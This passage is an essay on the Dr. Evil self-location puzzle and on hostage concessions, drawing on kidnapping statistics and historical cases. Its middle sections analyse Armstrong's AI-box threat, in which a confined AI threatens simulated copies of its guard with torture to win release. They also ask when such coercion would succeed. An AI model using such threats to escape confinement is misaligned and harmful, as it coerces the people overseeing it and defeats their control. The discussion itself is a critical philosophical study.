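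Elga thinks Dr. Evil should surrender, even though the Force can't reach him and he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. Whoever is reading the message knows that two people are having exactly this experience, and that one of them has misleading memories of growing up as Dr. Evil. He can't tell from the experience which one he is, so he should think it equally likely that he is Dr. Evil and that he is Dup. His plans aren't worth such a risk of torture. Elga therefore thinks he shouldn't simply resolve to stay certain that he is Dr. Evil, even if he doesn't mind that Dup would be just as certain and wrong.

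The general rule behind this is Elga's indifference principle, which says that a person should give equal credence, or degree of belief, to two predicaments that belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside. The principle doesn't require equal credence in living an ordinary life and being a brain in a vat that receives false experiences, because those are two different ways for the world to be. Elga thinks equal credence in that case would be absurd.

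Elga illustrates the difference with a story the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that their experiences come from a program labelled "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". Unlike most of us, he has good reason to wonder whether he is a brain in a vat. If many of the brains are in exactly his state of mind, the principle implies that he is probably one of them.

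### The coin toss and the coma

Elga argues for the principle with a story about a man named Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. In the morning, Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Elga makes three claims about what Al should then believe:

1. The chance of heads is 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, the chance of heads would still be 10%, because the coin had no bearing on the duplication.
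3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, the chance of heads would still be 10%.

Let a be his credence that he is Al. By the first two claims, his credence in heads and being Al is 0.1a, and his credence in tails and being the duplicate is 0.9(1 - a). The third claim then requires

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 - a)) = 0.1,

which is true only if a is one half.

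The third claim is the controversial one, and Elga supports it with a variant of the story. If the coin lands heads, the researchers let Al wake and put the duplicate into a coma. If it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes has therefore learned exactly what the third claim describes. Someone was going to wake with these memories however the coin landed, so Elga thinks that waking is no evidence of how it landed. Otherwise, whoever woke would say with relief that he had made it, even if he was the duplicate.

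Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) object in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* that this reasoning is circular. Suppose Al would have been 90% sure of being Al if both had woken. When he learns that only one of them has woken, his credence in heads should rise from 10% to 50%, because Al wakes only if the coin lands heads. It stays at 10% only if he began by thinking he was equally likely to be Al or the copy, which is what Elga set out to prove.

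Elga replied by email that one could accept the third claim as a premise because it is appealing in its own right. They agree that this would remove the circularity, but they don't find the claim appealing unless one already accepts the principle. They also think that an even split is a reasonable default when nothing favours either possibility. On their view, Dr. Evil may reason as Elga recommends, but he could also stay almost sure that he is Dr. Evil without contradicting himself.

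### Risk and uncertainty

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, goes further and doubts that Dr. Evil should have any precise credence about who he is. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot the same definite chance, but nobody has comparable grounds for assigning a definite chance to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson calls the roulette case one of risk and the attack one of uncertainty, and thinks that Dr. Evil's question about who he is is also a case of uncertainty.

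A range of values can represent this kind of ignorance. Dr. Evil could assign a range of 40% to 60%, 20% to 80%, or even 0% to 100% to the chance that he is the duplicate, and the same range to the chance that he is the original. He would then treat the two possibilities alike without giving each a credence of 50%. But he might still surrender if he thought the chance of torture was at least 20%. Weatherson's objection lets him refuse only if the range includes chances small enough for him to ignore.

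Weatherson uses a horse race to show what is wrong with the coma argument. Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to bet on. Jane knows this, so she thinks there is a one in six chance that the die landed on two. She knows nothing about the horses. Then she hears that Mack won, which means the die landed on two if and only if horse two won. She should now be as unsure about the die as she is about the horse. In the same way, when Al wakes he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al, so he should become as unsure about the coin as he is about who he is.

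The indifference principle also causes a problem when the number of duplicates is infinite. Suppose Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman and gives each a serial number. The principle implies that her chance of having any particular number is zero, yet she certainly has one of them. Most accounts of probability don't allow this, because they require the chances of separate possibilities to add up to the chance that one of them is true. Some philosophers reject that requirement, and Weatherson grants that the argument is not decisive.

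A real captive could make only finitely many copies, but Weatherson describes a case in which the mere possibility of infinitely many is enough to cause a problem. Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures his prisoner if it lands on six. Otherwise he releases him, makes two duplicates of him and rolls again to decide whether to torture them both. If he spares them, he makes two duplicates of each, and so on. Each prisoner's fate depends on one roll, so his chance of torture seems to be one in six. But the group that Dr. Evil tortures is always the last, and it contains more than half of all the prisoners he ever holds: one out of one, two out of three, four out of seven, and so on. A prisoner who thinks he is equally likely to be any of them will put his chance of torture above one half.

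### A confined AI that copies its guard

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, wrote the AI version of the puzzle in 2010. Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a half-joking essay for April Fools' Day, retells it. A confined AI tells its guard that it is simulating a million conscious copies of her and will torture them unless she lets it out. She replies that she doesn't care about copies. The AI then says it made them five minutes ago and they are all hearing this conversation, and asks how likely she is to be the real one. In Armstrong's version, the AI will torture only the copies that refuse to release it.

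If the AI has made N copies, the indifference principle gives the guard a credence of N/(N + 1) that she is one of them. Let T be the cost of the torture to the person who suffers it, and R the cost of a real release. If she is a copy, refusing costs T and agreeing to release the AI does nothing, because a simulated gate leads nowhere. If she is the real guard, releasing it costs R and refusing costs nothing. On average,

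- refusing costs her T × N/(N + 1), and
- releasing costs her R × 1/(N + 1).

Releasing the AI therefore looks better when NT is greater than R. Suppose that T is 100 and R is 1,000,000.

| Copies | Credence that she is a copy | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 500,000 |
| 100 | 99% | 99 | 9,901 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 100 | 1 |

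With more than 10,000 copies, the guard seems to have a good reason to release the captive, even though the release would be 10,000 times as bad as the torture. The expected harm from refusing barely changes after the first hundred copies, but the expected harm from releasing keeps falling, because she becomes less likely to be the person whose choice to release would do any harm.

The result depends heavily on the even split. With these stakes, the guard should release the AI only if she is more than 99.99% sure of being a copy. Dr. Evil might surrender even if he were much less sure of being a copy, because he has only his plans to lose. If Weatherson is right, or if Azhar and colleagues are right that the principle is only a reasonable default, the guard isn't required to be that sure.

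### Copies who decide alike

A causal reasoner would accept the calculation above, in which a copy's choice has no effect on the outside world. But exact copies reach the same decision, so if the guard decides to release the AI, the real guard does too, even if she is a copy. According to Slate Star Codex, all million and one versions, including the real one, will probably want to do what the AI says.

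In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) works out how people in such a position should choose. His main example is Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if tails, and can't remember any earlier waking. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She will make the same choice each time, so after tails she buys two coupons or none.

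If she pays £x for each coupon and adds up the money from all her wakings, her expected gain is half of 2(1 - x) from tails minus half of x from heads. That equals 1 - 1.5x, so she should pay up to 67p. If she cares about the average per waking instead, her expected gain is 0.5 - x, and she should pay no more than 50p. The most she should pay therefore depends on how she values her other wakings, and Armstrong reaches both answers without deciding how likely she should think it, on waking, that the coin landed tails.

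The guard's choice depends on her values in the same way. If she adds up the suffering of every copy, the total harm is NT if all the versions of her refuse and R if they all release the AI. She should then release it when NT is greater than R, exactly as in the causal calculation. But if she cares about the average suffering of all the versions, she should refuse, because the harm from refusing is slightly less than 100 however many copies there are, while the harm from releasing the AI is 1,000,000.

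A guard who fears only for herself should also refuse, as long as she cares what happens in the outside world even if she isn't in it. Refusing risks a loss of 100, but agreeing guarantees that the real guard will let the AI out. The number of copies can lead her to give in only if she adds their suffering together, ignores the link between their choices, or stops caring about the outside world when she imagines being a copy.

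Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that even the guard's credence that she is a copy is a matter of what she values. Someone who wakes without an alarm can estimate the time, because a biological process woke her at a particular time. But no process places a person in Dr. Evil rather than in his duplicate, Dup. Adlam sees no physical fact, beyond the facts about each of them, that a credence could reflect.

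Adlam adapts an example to show how much room this leaves for different preferences. Scientists make five copies of a woman and number them 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. They keep the copies in comas for a year and feed each one in proportion to her number. When the copies wake, each has to bet on her number before she can find out how heavy she is. They should all bet on 1 if they want as many copies as possible to win, but on 10 if they care about each copy in proportion to her weight. Adlam thinks neither preference is irrational.

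On this view, the AI can argue that the guard should act as if she were probably a copy, provided she cares equally about everyone in her state of mind, but it can't prove that she probably is one. This is a strong reply to the claim that reason requires her to give in. It may not comfort her much, because if she is a copy, she will feel the torture whatever she has decided to care about.

Philosophers still debate whether we need self-locating beliefs. Elga's *Decision Theory* (2025), a Princeton seminar syllabus, devotes one week to reasons for thinking we do and the next to reasons for thinking we don't.

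### Whether the captive has made the copies

In Elga's case, Dr. Evil has no doubt about the threat because he knows that the Force tells the truth, but a guard would have many doubts. The AI has only exchanged text with her, which is very little to rebuild a mind from. In Armstrong's version, it threatens each copy with a thousand subjective years of torture. If the real guard could switch the machine off within a minute, the AI would have to run each of a million minds more than 500 million times faster than real life to finish the torture in time.

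The AI would also gain little by doing what it says. The guard can't see inside the machine, so she couldn't tell a false claim from a true one, and a false claim would take no computing power. Like other captives, the AI would need some way to commit itself to the threat, and the guard would need some way to check that commitment.

How much such doubts help her depends on how she compares a world that contains the copies with one that doesn't. The indifference principle covers only how she should divide her credence if the copies exist. Armstrong describes two rival rules for comparing the worlds. Under the self-sampling assumption, she keeps the odds that an outside observer would give to each world, then divides her credence within each one. Under the self-indication assumption, she gives a world more weight the more people in her position it contains.

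| Chance, to an outsider, that the AI has made a million copies | Credence that she is a copy (self-sampling) | Credence that she is a copy (self-indication) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| 1% | 1% | 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 50% |

With the figures used above, a guard who follows the self-sampling assumption will refuse unless she is almost certain that the AI is telling the truth. One who follows the self-indication assumption will give in if she thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the AI is telling the truth. A guard who adds up the suffering of all the copies has the same 1% threshold, because she multiplies their total suffering by the chance that they exist.

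An AI could try to overcome the guard's doubts by claiming to have made more copies. If it claimed a billion, the limit would fall from 1% to 0.001%. But a larger claim is harder to believe, because the AI would need a thousand times as much computing power. If the guard thinks that each tenfold increase in the number of copies makes the claim at least ten times less likely to be true, the AI gains nothing by exaggerating.

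The AI might also know too little to copy the guard accurately. Suppose it invents a million other guards instead, each with a different past. The indifference principle no longer applies, because none of them is in her state of mind. She could still worry that she is one of the invented guards, but that is closer to the ordinary worry about being a brain in a vat, and Elga thinks a person may reasonably give that very little credence. If she does take the worry seriously, however, she loses one reason to refuse. An invented guard's choice may have no connection with the real guard's, so she might be tortured for refusing without keeping the AI confined.

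### Refusal as a policy

The calculations so far assume the copies exist, but the AI would make them only to win its freedom. If it can model the guard well enough to copy her, it can probably also predict her answer, and the functional argument for refusing other threats applies here. An AI that foresees a refusal has no reason to make the copies, so a guard who would refuse prevents their creation and protects the outside world.

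As with other threats, refusing is the better policy if the chance that the AI carries out the threat anyway is low enough. For a guard who adds up the copies' suffering, that chance must be below R/(NT), which is 1% with a million copies and the same R and T as before.

If the AI can't be deterred, the original inequality applies again, and a guard who cares about the copies' total suffering should give in whenever NT is greater than R. A guard who cares about the average should still refuse, because even being certain to be tortured is less bad than the release. As with the AI's honesty, the more copies the AI can make, the surer a guard who cares about the total has to be that refusing would have deterred it.

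If the AI predicts the guard's answer by running a copy of her, it has to make at least one copy before it knows whether the threat will work. A guard who would refuse may therefore be that trial copy when she hears the threat. Once the AI has learned that she refuses, it gains nothing by torturing her or making a million more copies, unless it has bound itself to do so. The chance of being the trial copy makes a policy of refusing less safe than it would be if the AI could predict her without simulating her. But a single copy's suffering is far too small to outweigh a release that would do 10,000 times as much harm.

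### A race to make copies

Elga was not entirely comfortable with the conclusion that Dr. Evil should surrender. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battle station in advance with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and each facing torture if it surrendered. On reading the Force's message, he would then think he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond by making thousands of brains that it would torture for not surrendering, and Dr. Evil could then make millions of his own. Elga disliked the idea that the fate of the Earth should depend on this kind of "brain race".

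One objection is that the defence undermines itself. Dr. Evil believes in the brains only because he remembers making them, and if he trusts that memory, he should also trust that he is the man who made them. Elga replies that someone with these memories can trust what they show about Dr. Evil's past without trusting that he is Dr. Evil. Similarly, someone given a transplanted memory of holding a one-eyed teddy bear could be confident that somebody once held such a bear, but not that she did.

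A guard's employers could also run copies of her. Suppose they arrange to run M copies, each of which will lose B if it agrees to release the AI. In the causal calculation, releasing the AI now looks better only when NT is greater than MB + R. If the AI makes a million copies and T and B are both 100, her employers would need 990,000 copies to cancel the threat. They could promise to reward the copies that refuse instead of punishing those that give in, and the calculation would be the same.

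Her employers would have some advantages in such a race, because the AI has only the computers inside its box, while they could wait until they had far more. The indifference principle covers people who live at different times in the same world, so copies they made years later would count as much as copies that exist now. But she would have to believe they would keep the promise. And if they punished the copies that gave in, they would be doing to her what the AI threatens to do.

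The race to make copies affects only guards whose answer depends on how many there are. If a guard will refuse regardless of the number, her employers don't need to make any, and an AI that understands this gains nothing by making them.

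## What happened when authorities gave in or refused

Whether a guard should give in depends partly on how captors behave. Governments' dealings with captors provide some evidence, mostly from political kidnappings. Faure (2015), in *Negotiating Hostages with Terrorists*, distinguishes kidnappings from sieges, in which the captors hold their hostages in hostile surroundings, such as a building ringed by police. The prisoner in the workshop is under siege, so he can't leave without the warden's help. A kidnapper in a hidden house can wait for months or sell the hostage to another group. Findings about kidnappers may therefore not fully apply to prisons.

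### Whether concessions lead to more kidnappings

In 2012 a senior US official, David Cohen, said kidnappers seemed to avoid Americans and Britons because they knew neither government would pay. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) tested this idea on kidnappings from 1978 to 2013. It compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten countries that reportedly make concessions (Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland). *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) gives the share of cases in which kidnappers won something.

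| Whose citizens the kidnappers held | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| The ten conceding countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The groups differ less than their reputations suggest. Before 2001, kidnappers of Americans won concessions slightly more often than kidnappers of people from the ten conceding countries. Jenkins thinks this may reflect both concessions by other governments and the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran.

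Even after 2001, kidnappers dealing with conceding countries succeeded in only 23.8% of recorded cases. That rate is too low to tempt the prisoner in the running example, who needs a chance above one third. At 23.8%, a kidnapping is worthwhile only if the kidnapper would lose less from failure than about 31% of what he would gain from success. At 10.7%, that threshold falls to about 12%. If kidnappers care only about concessions, the difference in policy changes the decision only for those whose potential loss is between about 12% and 31% of their potential gain.

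Brandt and his colleagues used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model to study how kidnappers' past successes affected the rate of later kidnappings. A Poisson model treats the number of kidnappings each month as varying randomly around an underlying rate. Changepoints are dates when the process behind that rate seems to have shifted, and the Bayesian method estimates how probable different dates and rates are.

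They found that from 2001 to 2013, such successes led to between 64% and 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Over the whole period from 1978, the range was 26% to 57%. Jenkins reports estimated increases of 80% for the European Union after 2006 and 72% for the conceding countries after 2008. These two estimates are not independent, because eight of the ten conceding countries are also in the European Union group.

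The 87% figure is an estimate of the increase in kidnappings of their citizens that the United States and Britain avoided by mostly refusing, not an actual decrease. In a university press release, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), Sandler summed up the effect as "trading one for one", meaning that each hostage a government buys back leads to roughly one more kidnapping.

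That rate would be high enough to justify refusal in the running example, where the warden should refuse if doing so would prevent more than one and a half later releases. Suppose that each release leads to m new threats, and that she gives in to those as well. The first release then leads to m + m² + m³ + ... later ones, a total that exceeds one and a half when m is above 0.6. If m is 1, as Sandler suggests, the total grows without limit. These later releases weaken the causal case for giving in, which is strongest when one concession doesn't encourage others.

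### Whether refusing protects a country's citizens

Other researchers have not found that refusing concessions reduces the number of people taken. Jenkins counts 356 Americans in a database of terrorist kidnappings between 1970 and 2016, compared with 149 Britons, 143 French citizens and 108 Germans. The United States and Britain, which have the clearest policies of refusal, come first and second. The United States adopted its policy in 1973, but kidnappers took 78 Americans in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s, not counting 1993, for which figures are missing.

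New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) finds no clear link between a country's policy on ransom and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It counts 1,185 Westerners taken by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. Using data on kidnappings of Westerners from 2001 to 2015, Loertscher and Milton also conclude in *Held Hostage* (2015) that nationality doesn't seem to affect whom kidnappers choose.

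These totals don't show how many kidnappings the policies prevented. More Americans than Germans may have been working in dangerous places, and some groups had particular reasons to attack Americans. A few large incidents can also change how countries rank. Jenkins notes that two incidents account for 77 of the Turkish hostages in Loertscher and Milton's data, and that a single group took 22 Italians at once in Niger.

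Brandt and his colleagues partly avoid this problem by following each group of countries over time, but they face another. If a kidnapping organisation grows in a region where many Europeans work, kidnappings of Europeans will rise whether or not their governments pay. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. He calls the statistical findings robust but thinks such circumstances need closer study.

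Danielle Gilbert, writing for the political science site Good Authority, describes the same division in the wider literature. Several think-tank reports find that refusing doesn't deter hostage-taking, while limited academic research finds that conceding encourages it. Both findings can be true if kidnappers don't know people's nationality when they take them.

Suppose half of the foreigners in a region come from countries that concede in 80% of cases, and half from countries that never concede. A gang that can't tell them apart has a 40% chance of success. If it has the same gains and losses as the prisoner in the workshop, it will go ahead. If the conceding countries gave in only 60% of the time, the overall chance would fall to 30% and the gang would kidnap no one. A comparison by nationality would not reveal this effect of policy, because the gang takes both kinds of foreigner equally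 often.

In this example, countries that refuse to pay gain nothing by it, because their citizens are as likely as anyone else to be taken and less likely to come home. The argument for a rule against release depends on captors knowing which guard they are dealing with, but opportunistic kidnappers don't know this. Loertscher and Milton find little support for the idea that kidnappers target particular nations, but they allow that ransoms may encourage groups to kidnap more people overall.

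### What the records leave out

Secret payments make it hard to tell which governments refused. In 1970, when guerrillas in Uruguay held an American official, the United States considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information. In 1985, hijackers of an American airliner demanded that Israel release more than 700 prisoners. Israel released some of them during the negotiations, saying this was unrelated to the hijacking, and released 700 more after the last hostages were free. Jenkins points out that these releases did not break official American policy, because the United States had not made them itself.

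If researchers record secret concessions as refusals, they will probably underestimate the difference between the effects of conceding and refusing. A guard who refuses can also lose some of the benefit if captors think she gave in secretly. When the Syrian branch of al-Qaeda freed the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis in 2014, for example, everyone involved denied that there had been a ransom. But people suspected a deal because the government of Qatar had negotiated his release and had reportedly arranged payments for European hostages.

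Some kidnappers have little reason to care about the government's policy. Of the 356 American cases, 118 had unknown perpetrators, mostly criminals who apparently wanted cash and would have accepted it from a family or an employer. Another 18 involved remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally ill, who probably didn't know the policy. Together these make up 38% of the cases. The warden can't use that figure in her calculation as the share of captives who are undeterrable, because nobody recorded the kidnappings that the policy prevented. If the policy prevented as many kidnappings as took place, the share would be only 19%.

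### What happens to the hostages

The evidence on what happens after a kidnapping is clearer. In March 2013, kidnappers in Syria seized two aid workers who were travelling together, Federico Motka of Italy and David Haines of Britain. The same group held both men in the same prison, released Motka in May 2014 and beheaded Haines four months later. Italy has reportedly paid ransoms, while Britain refuses to.

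Loertscher and Milton found that Sunni jihadist groups executed 47% of their American hostages, compared with 12% of other Western hostages. Release rates ranged from 85% for Turks and 81% for Italians to 24% for Britons and 16% for Americans. New America similarly reports that jihadists freed 81% of hostages from the European Union outside Britain, but only 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. Fourteen of the 16 continental Europeans whom Islamic State held in Syria came home, but none of the four Americans it held there did.

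This supports the assumption that many captors who get what they want will spare the hostage, but the size of the effect is less certain. The warden should open the gate only if that lowers the chance of death by more than 40 percentage points, and the gap between American and other Western execution rates is 35 points. Jenkins thinks policy explains only part of this gap, because these groups were especially hostile to the United States and wanted revenge for its wars. But the 12% rate for other Western hostages includes Britons and others for whom nobody paid, so paying may reduce the danger by more than the gap suggests.

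A guard may also be able to attempt a rescue, which the worked example leaves out. New America found that 20% of attempts to free hostages from jihadists killed the hostage. In 2010, after a raid failed to free an aid worker kidnapped in Niger, French President Sarkozy's government resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 deaths among French hostages in New America's data came after that raid. New America attributes the increase to the tougher policy, but some of the hostages died during raids or in reprisals for them, so the figures don't show the effect of refusing alone.

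### Kidnappings in South America

Some of the strongest evidence that concessions invite further demands comes from Brazil. In September 1969, urban guerrillas kidnapped the US ambassador, and the government released 15 prisoners for his return. The guerrillas kidnapped the Japanese consul general in early 1970, and the government gave in again. It released 40 prisoners for the German ambassador in June and agreed to release 70 for the Swiss ambassador after his kidnapping in December. The guerrillas seem to have learned from each success, as the argument about later threats assumes.

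Uruguay's government, by contrast, refused in 1970 when the Tupamaro guerrillas demanded 150 prisoners in exchange for Dan Mitrione, an American public safety adviser, and two other hostages. The guerrillas killed Mitrione. They went on kidnapping people, and seized the British ambassador the following January. Many of their kidnappings were for publicity and came with no demands, so a refusal could not deprive them of their main reward. The same is true of a prisoner who gains fame from a siege even if the warden refuses him.

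Argentina's government also refused, but guerrillas there found others who would pay. They began kidnapping company executives, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A guard's rule against giving in binds only that guard, so captors may just threaten someone else.

By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries, despite their different policies. Jenkins attributes the decline mostly to the destruction of the groups responsible, although he doesn't endorse the methods, which included arbitrary arrests and torture. Brazil, for example, followed its prisoner releases with mass arrests, including a reported 8,000 at the time of the Swiss ambassador's kidnapping.

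He also points to criminal kidnappings in the United States. Families there routinely pay, often with help from the FBI, but kidnapping for ransom is rare because kidnappers usually end up in prison. This fits Selten's model, in which a high enough risk of punishment makes kidnapping unprofitable even when the family always pays. Force may work less well against other captors. Brandt and his colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings. They attribute this to the dominance of religious fundamentalists.

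### West Germany gives in

West Germany tried both giving in and refusing within a few weeks. On 27 February 1975, three days before West Berlin's election, a left-wing group called the 2 June Movement kidnapped Peter Lorenz, the conservative candidate for mayor. In *Nur eingeschränkte Krisenbereitschaft*, Dahlke reconstructs the government's response from state archives. The kidnappers wanted people arrested at a protest released and six convicted prisoners flown out of the country with 20,000 marks each. They also told the police to stop all searches and demanded that Heinrich Albertz, a pastor and former mayor, accompany the prisoners.

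The government gave in. One of the six prisoners refused to go, according to The Berliner, and the other five flew to South Yemen. The kidnappers then released Lorenz unharmed, less than a week after seizing him.

The people deciding had interests of their own. Lorenz's opponent, the sitting mayor Klaus Schütz, argued strongly for an exchange. Dahlke observes that Schütz's political survival depended on Lorenz staying alive. Helmut Kohl, the national leader of Lorenz's party, also argued for an exchange, probably out of friendship. In a poll during the kidnapping, 56% of the public favoured giving in and 31% opposed it. In the simple model, the guard has one set of losses to weigh, but Schütz and Kohl may well have counted Lorenz's death as a greater loss than the public interest required.

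Helmut Schmidt, then chancellor, later said in *»Ich würde wieder genauso handeln«* (Bärnthaler and Herwig, 2013) that he had approved the exchange while ill with a high fever, and woke the next morning convinced that it was a mistake he must never repeat. In Dahlke's slightly different account, Schmidt cited his illness and abstained at the decisive moment, when he would have had no majority for refusing.

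Both sides kept their word. After Lorenz's release, officials argued over whether to ask South Yemen to send the five prisoners back. Schütz insisted on honouring the agreement, probably because he feared reprisals, and the authorities eventually began a worldwide search that left out Yemen. The Christian Science Monitor's *Six W. German extremists sentenced for kidnapping* reports that a Berlin court later gave six people prison terms of up to 15 years for the abduction. A government can therefore give in and still punish the captors, as long as it hasn't promised them immunity.

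The releases did harm that nobody could have measured in advance. One of the five, Verena Becker, joined the Red Army Faction (RAF), another left-wing terrorist group. In 2012 a court convicted her as an accessory to the RAF's 1977 murder of Siegfried Buback, the federal prosecutor who had led the investigation into Lorenz's kidnapping. In the worked example, such crimes are part of the 40 that the guard loses by opening the gate.

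The government considered announcing that it would never give in again. An interior ministry paper argued that this would not have prevented the kidnapping, and that the government might have to back away from the statement in a particular case. The officials had just faced this problem, which is known as time inconsistency. In role-plays of the AI version, some volunteers playing the gatekeeper also gave in, though they had meant to refuse.

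### West Germany refuses

On 24 April 1975, about seven weeks after Lorenz came home, the RAF seized the West German embassy in Stockholm and demanded the release of prisoners. This time the government refused. Two embassy staff and two of the attackers died, according to Wikipedia's *West German Embassy siege in Stockholm*.

The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the success of Lorenz's kidnapping encouraged the attack on the embassy. Less than a week before the kidnapping, the interior ministry had warned of an acute danger that terrorists would try to free prisoners, so the RAF might have attacked the embassy even if Lorenz's kidnappers had failed.

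Schmidt said that Stockholm ended the practice of exchanging prisoners, and that the main party leaders silently accepted this. Like the secret device in *Dr. Strangelove*, a silent policy can't deter people who don't know about it. The RAF could see only that the government had given in once and refused once. A captor who gave those two cases equal weight would have put the chance of release at one half, well above the one third that the prisoner in the workshop needs.

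On 5 September 1977 the RAF kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the head of the employers' association, and killed his driver and three police guards. DW's *Hanns Martin Schleyer* (2017) says that the kidnappers demanded the release of 11 RAF members from a Stuttgart prison, and that by 11 o'clock that night the chancellery had agreed not to release them.

The government didn't tell Schleyer's family the truth. His son, Hanns-Eberhard Schleyer, recalled in the 2013 interview he gave jointly with Schmidt that the justice minister telephoned every day to say there was no news. When the kidnappers told the son to deliver $15 million, the government stopped the delivery by leaking the plan to the press. He then asked the constitutional court to order an exchange, and it refused. He later thought it would have been kinder to tell the family the truth from the start.

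A rule that people accept before anyone is in danger can be very hard for their families to accept later. Schleyer had told his son that summer that if something happened to him, he would accept whatever the government thought right. Schmidt and his wife went further and put on record that they did not want to be exchanged. Schleyer's son still did everything he could to get his father back, and Schmidt told him he found this entirely understandable.

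During the sixth week, hijackers seized a Lufthansa airliner to add to the pressure. Schmidt said that the 87 people on board then mattered more than one man. In Lapan and Sandler's model, hostages of such value might make a government abandon its pledge. But a police unit stormed the plane in Mogadishu and freed the passengers. According to the government's biography of the chancellor, *Helmut Schmidt (1974–1982)*, the kidnappers then murdered Schleyer and the imprisoned terrorists killed themselves. The government kept its pledge partly because it had found another way to save the passengers.

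Schmidt believed the refusal had worked, because German terrorists took no more hostages afterwards. But he added that they turned to "pure murder" instead, naming three later victims. Hanns-Eberhard Schleyer replied that refusing had not prevented further violence, and that the state would have been stronger if it had saved his father. Schmidt said he sympathised with this view but couldn't share it.

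Neither man could prove his case. The RAF may well have learned from a refusal that taking hostages would not get its prisoners released, as one would expect from the argument for a rule. But a captive who is deterred from making a threat may still do harm. In the worked example, he does nothing and the guard loses nothing. If he instead commits a murder for his own reasons, deterring him brings much less benefit. The RAF was also losing public support after 1977, which may have led it to change its methods whatever the government did.

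### Israel's prisoner exchanges

Jenkins notes that Israel, despite its reputation for toughness, has released thousands of prisoners over the years for a much smaller number of hostages. In October 2011 it exchanged 1,027 prisoners for one soldier, Gilad Shalit, whom Hamas had held for more than five years. One of the prisoners was Yahya Sinwar, who later led Hamas in Gaza and helped plan the attack of 7 October 2023. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages, and Hamas said it would use them to free more prisoners.

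The case matters for how a guard should estimate the harm from a release, because most released prisoners may do little damage while one does an enormous amount. If the 2023 attack would not have happened had Sinwar stayed in prison, the 2011 exchange led to more than one death for each prisoner released, even if all the others lived peacefully. But Hamas might have found another leader who planned something similar, so it would be wrong to attribute every death to the exchange.

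More exchanges followed the attack. During the ceasefire that began in January 2025, Hamas and its allies returned 33 Israeli hostages, eight of them dead, and Israel released nearly 2,000 prisoners and detainees. In October 2025 Hamas returned the last 20 living hostages, and Israel released about 250 prisoners serving long sentences and about 1,700 people it had detained in Gaza during the war.

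Israelis who support such exchanges argue that a country that conscripts its young people owes it to them to bring them home, and that it shouldn't let a known person die to prevent a harm that may never happen. Opponents answer that the later victims are just as real, although nobody can name them yet, and that each exchange makes Israelis more valuable to kidnap. The supporters' argument adds to the harm from refusing, because soldiers and their families may lose faith in a state that abandons captives, while the opponents' argument adds to the harm from release. Both sides can accept the same theory and still disagree about how large these harms are.

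### The Atlanta and Oakdale uprisings

The closest real parallel to the scene in the workshop happened in November 1987 at two US federal facilities holding Cubans who had come to the country in the 1980 boatlift. Many had finished sentences for crimes committed in America, but the government wouldn't release them and Cuba wouldn't take them back. When the State Department announced that Cuba would now accept about 2,500 people, detainees in Oakdale, Louisiana, rioted and took staff hostage. Detainees in Atlanta did the same two days later. Together, the two groups held more than 100 hostages.

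Their main demand was that the government not send them to Cuba. The attorney general, Edwin Meese, offered to suspend the deportations and have officials review each man's case. Agustín Román, a Cuban-born Catholic bishop whom the detainees trusted, urged them to accept. The Oakdale detainees released their hostages after eight days and the Atlanta detainees after 11. All the hostages survived, but one detainee in Atlanta was shot dead.

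The government conceded a hearing instead of releasing everyone or simply refusing. This lay between the two choices in the worked example and gave up far less than a full release would have. The government could also argue that it owed a hearing anyway to men who had served their sentences. But the men got it by taking hostages, a tactic other detainees could copy.

The agreement also required the detainees to trust that the government would keep its promise after they released the hostages. Román's support helped build that trust. The government later reviewed the cases and released many of the men, but deported others.

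In August 1991, Cuban detainees awaiting deportation took hostages at a federal prison in Talladega, Alabama. The authorities did not make an agreement with them, as they had in 1987, and after ten days an FBI team stormed the building and freed the hostages unharmed. The detainees may have been following the example of 1987, but they also faced the same deportation that had set off the uprisings that year.
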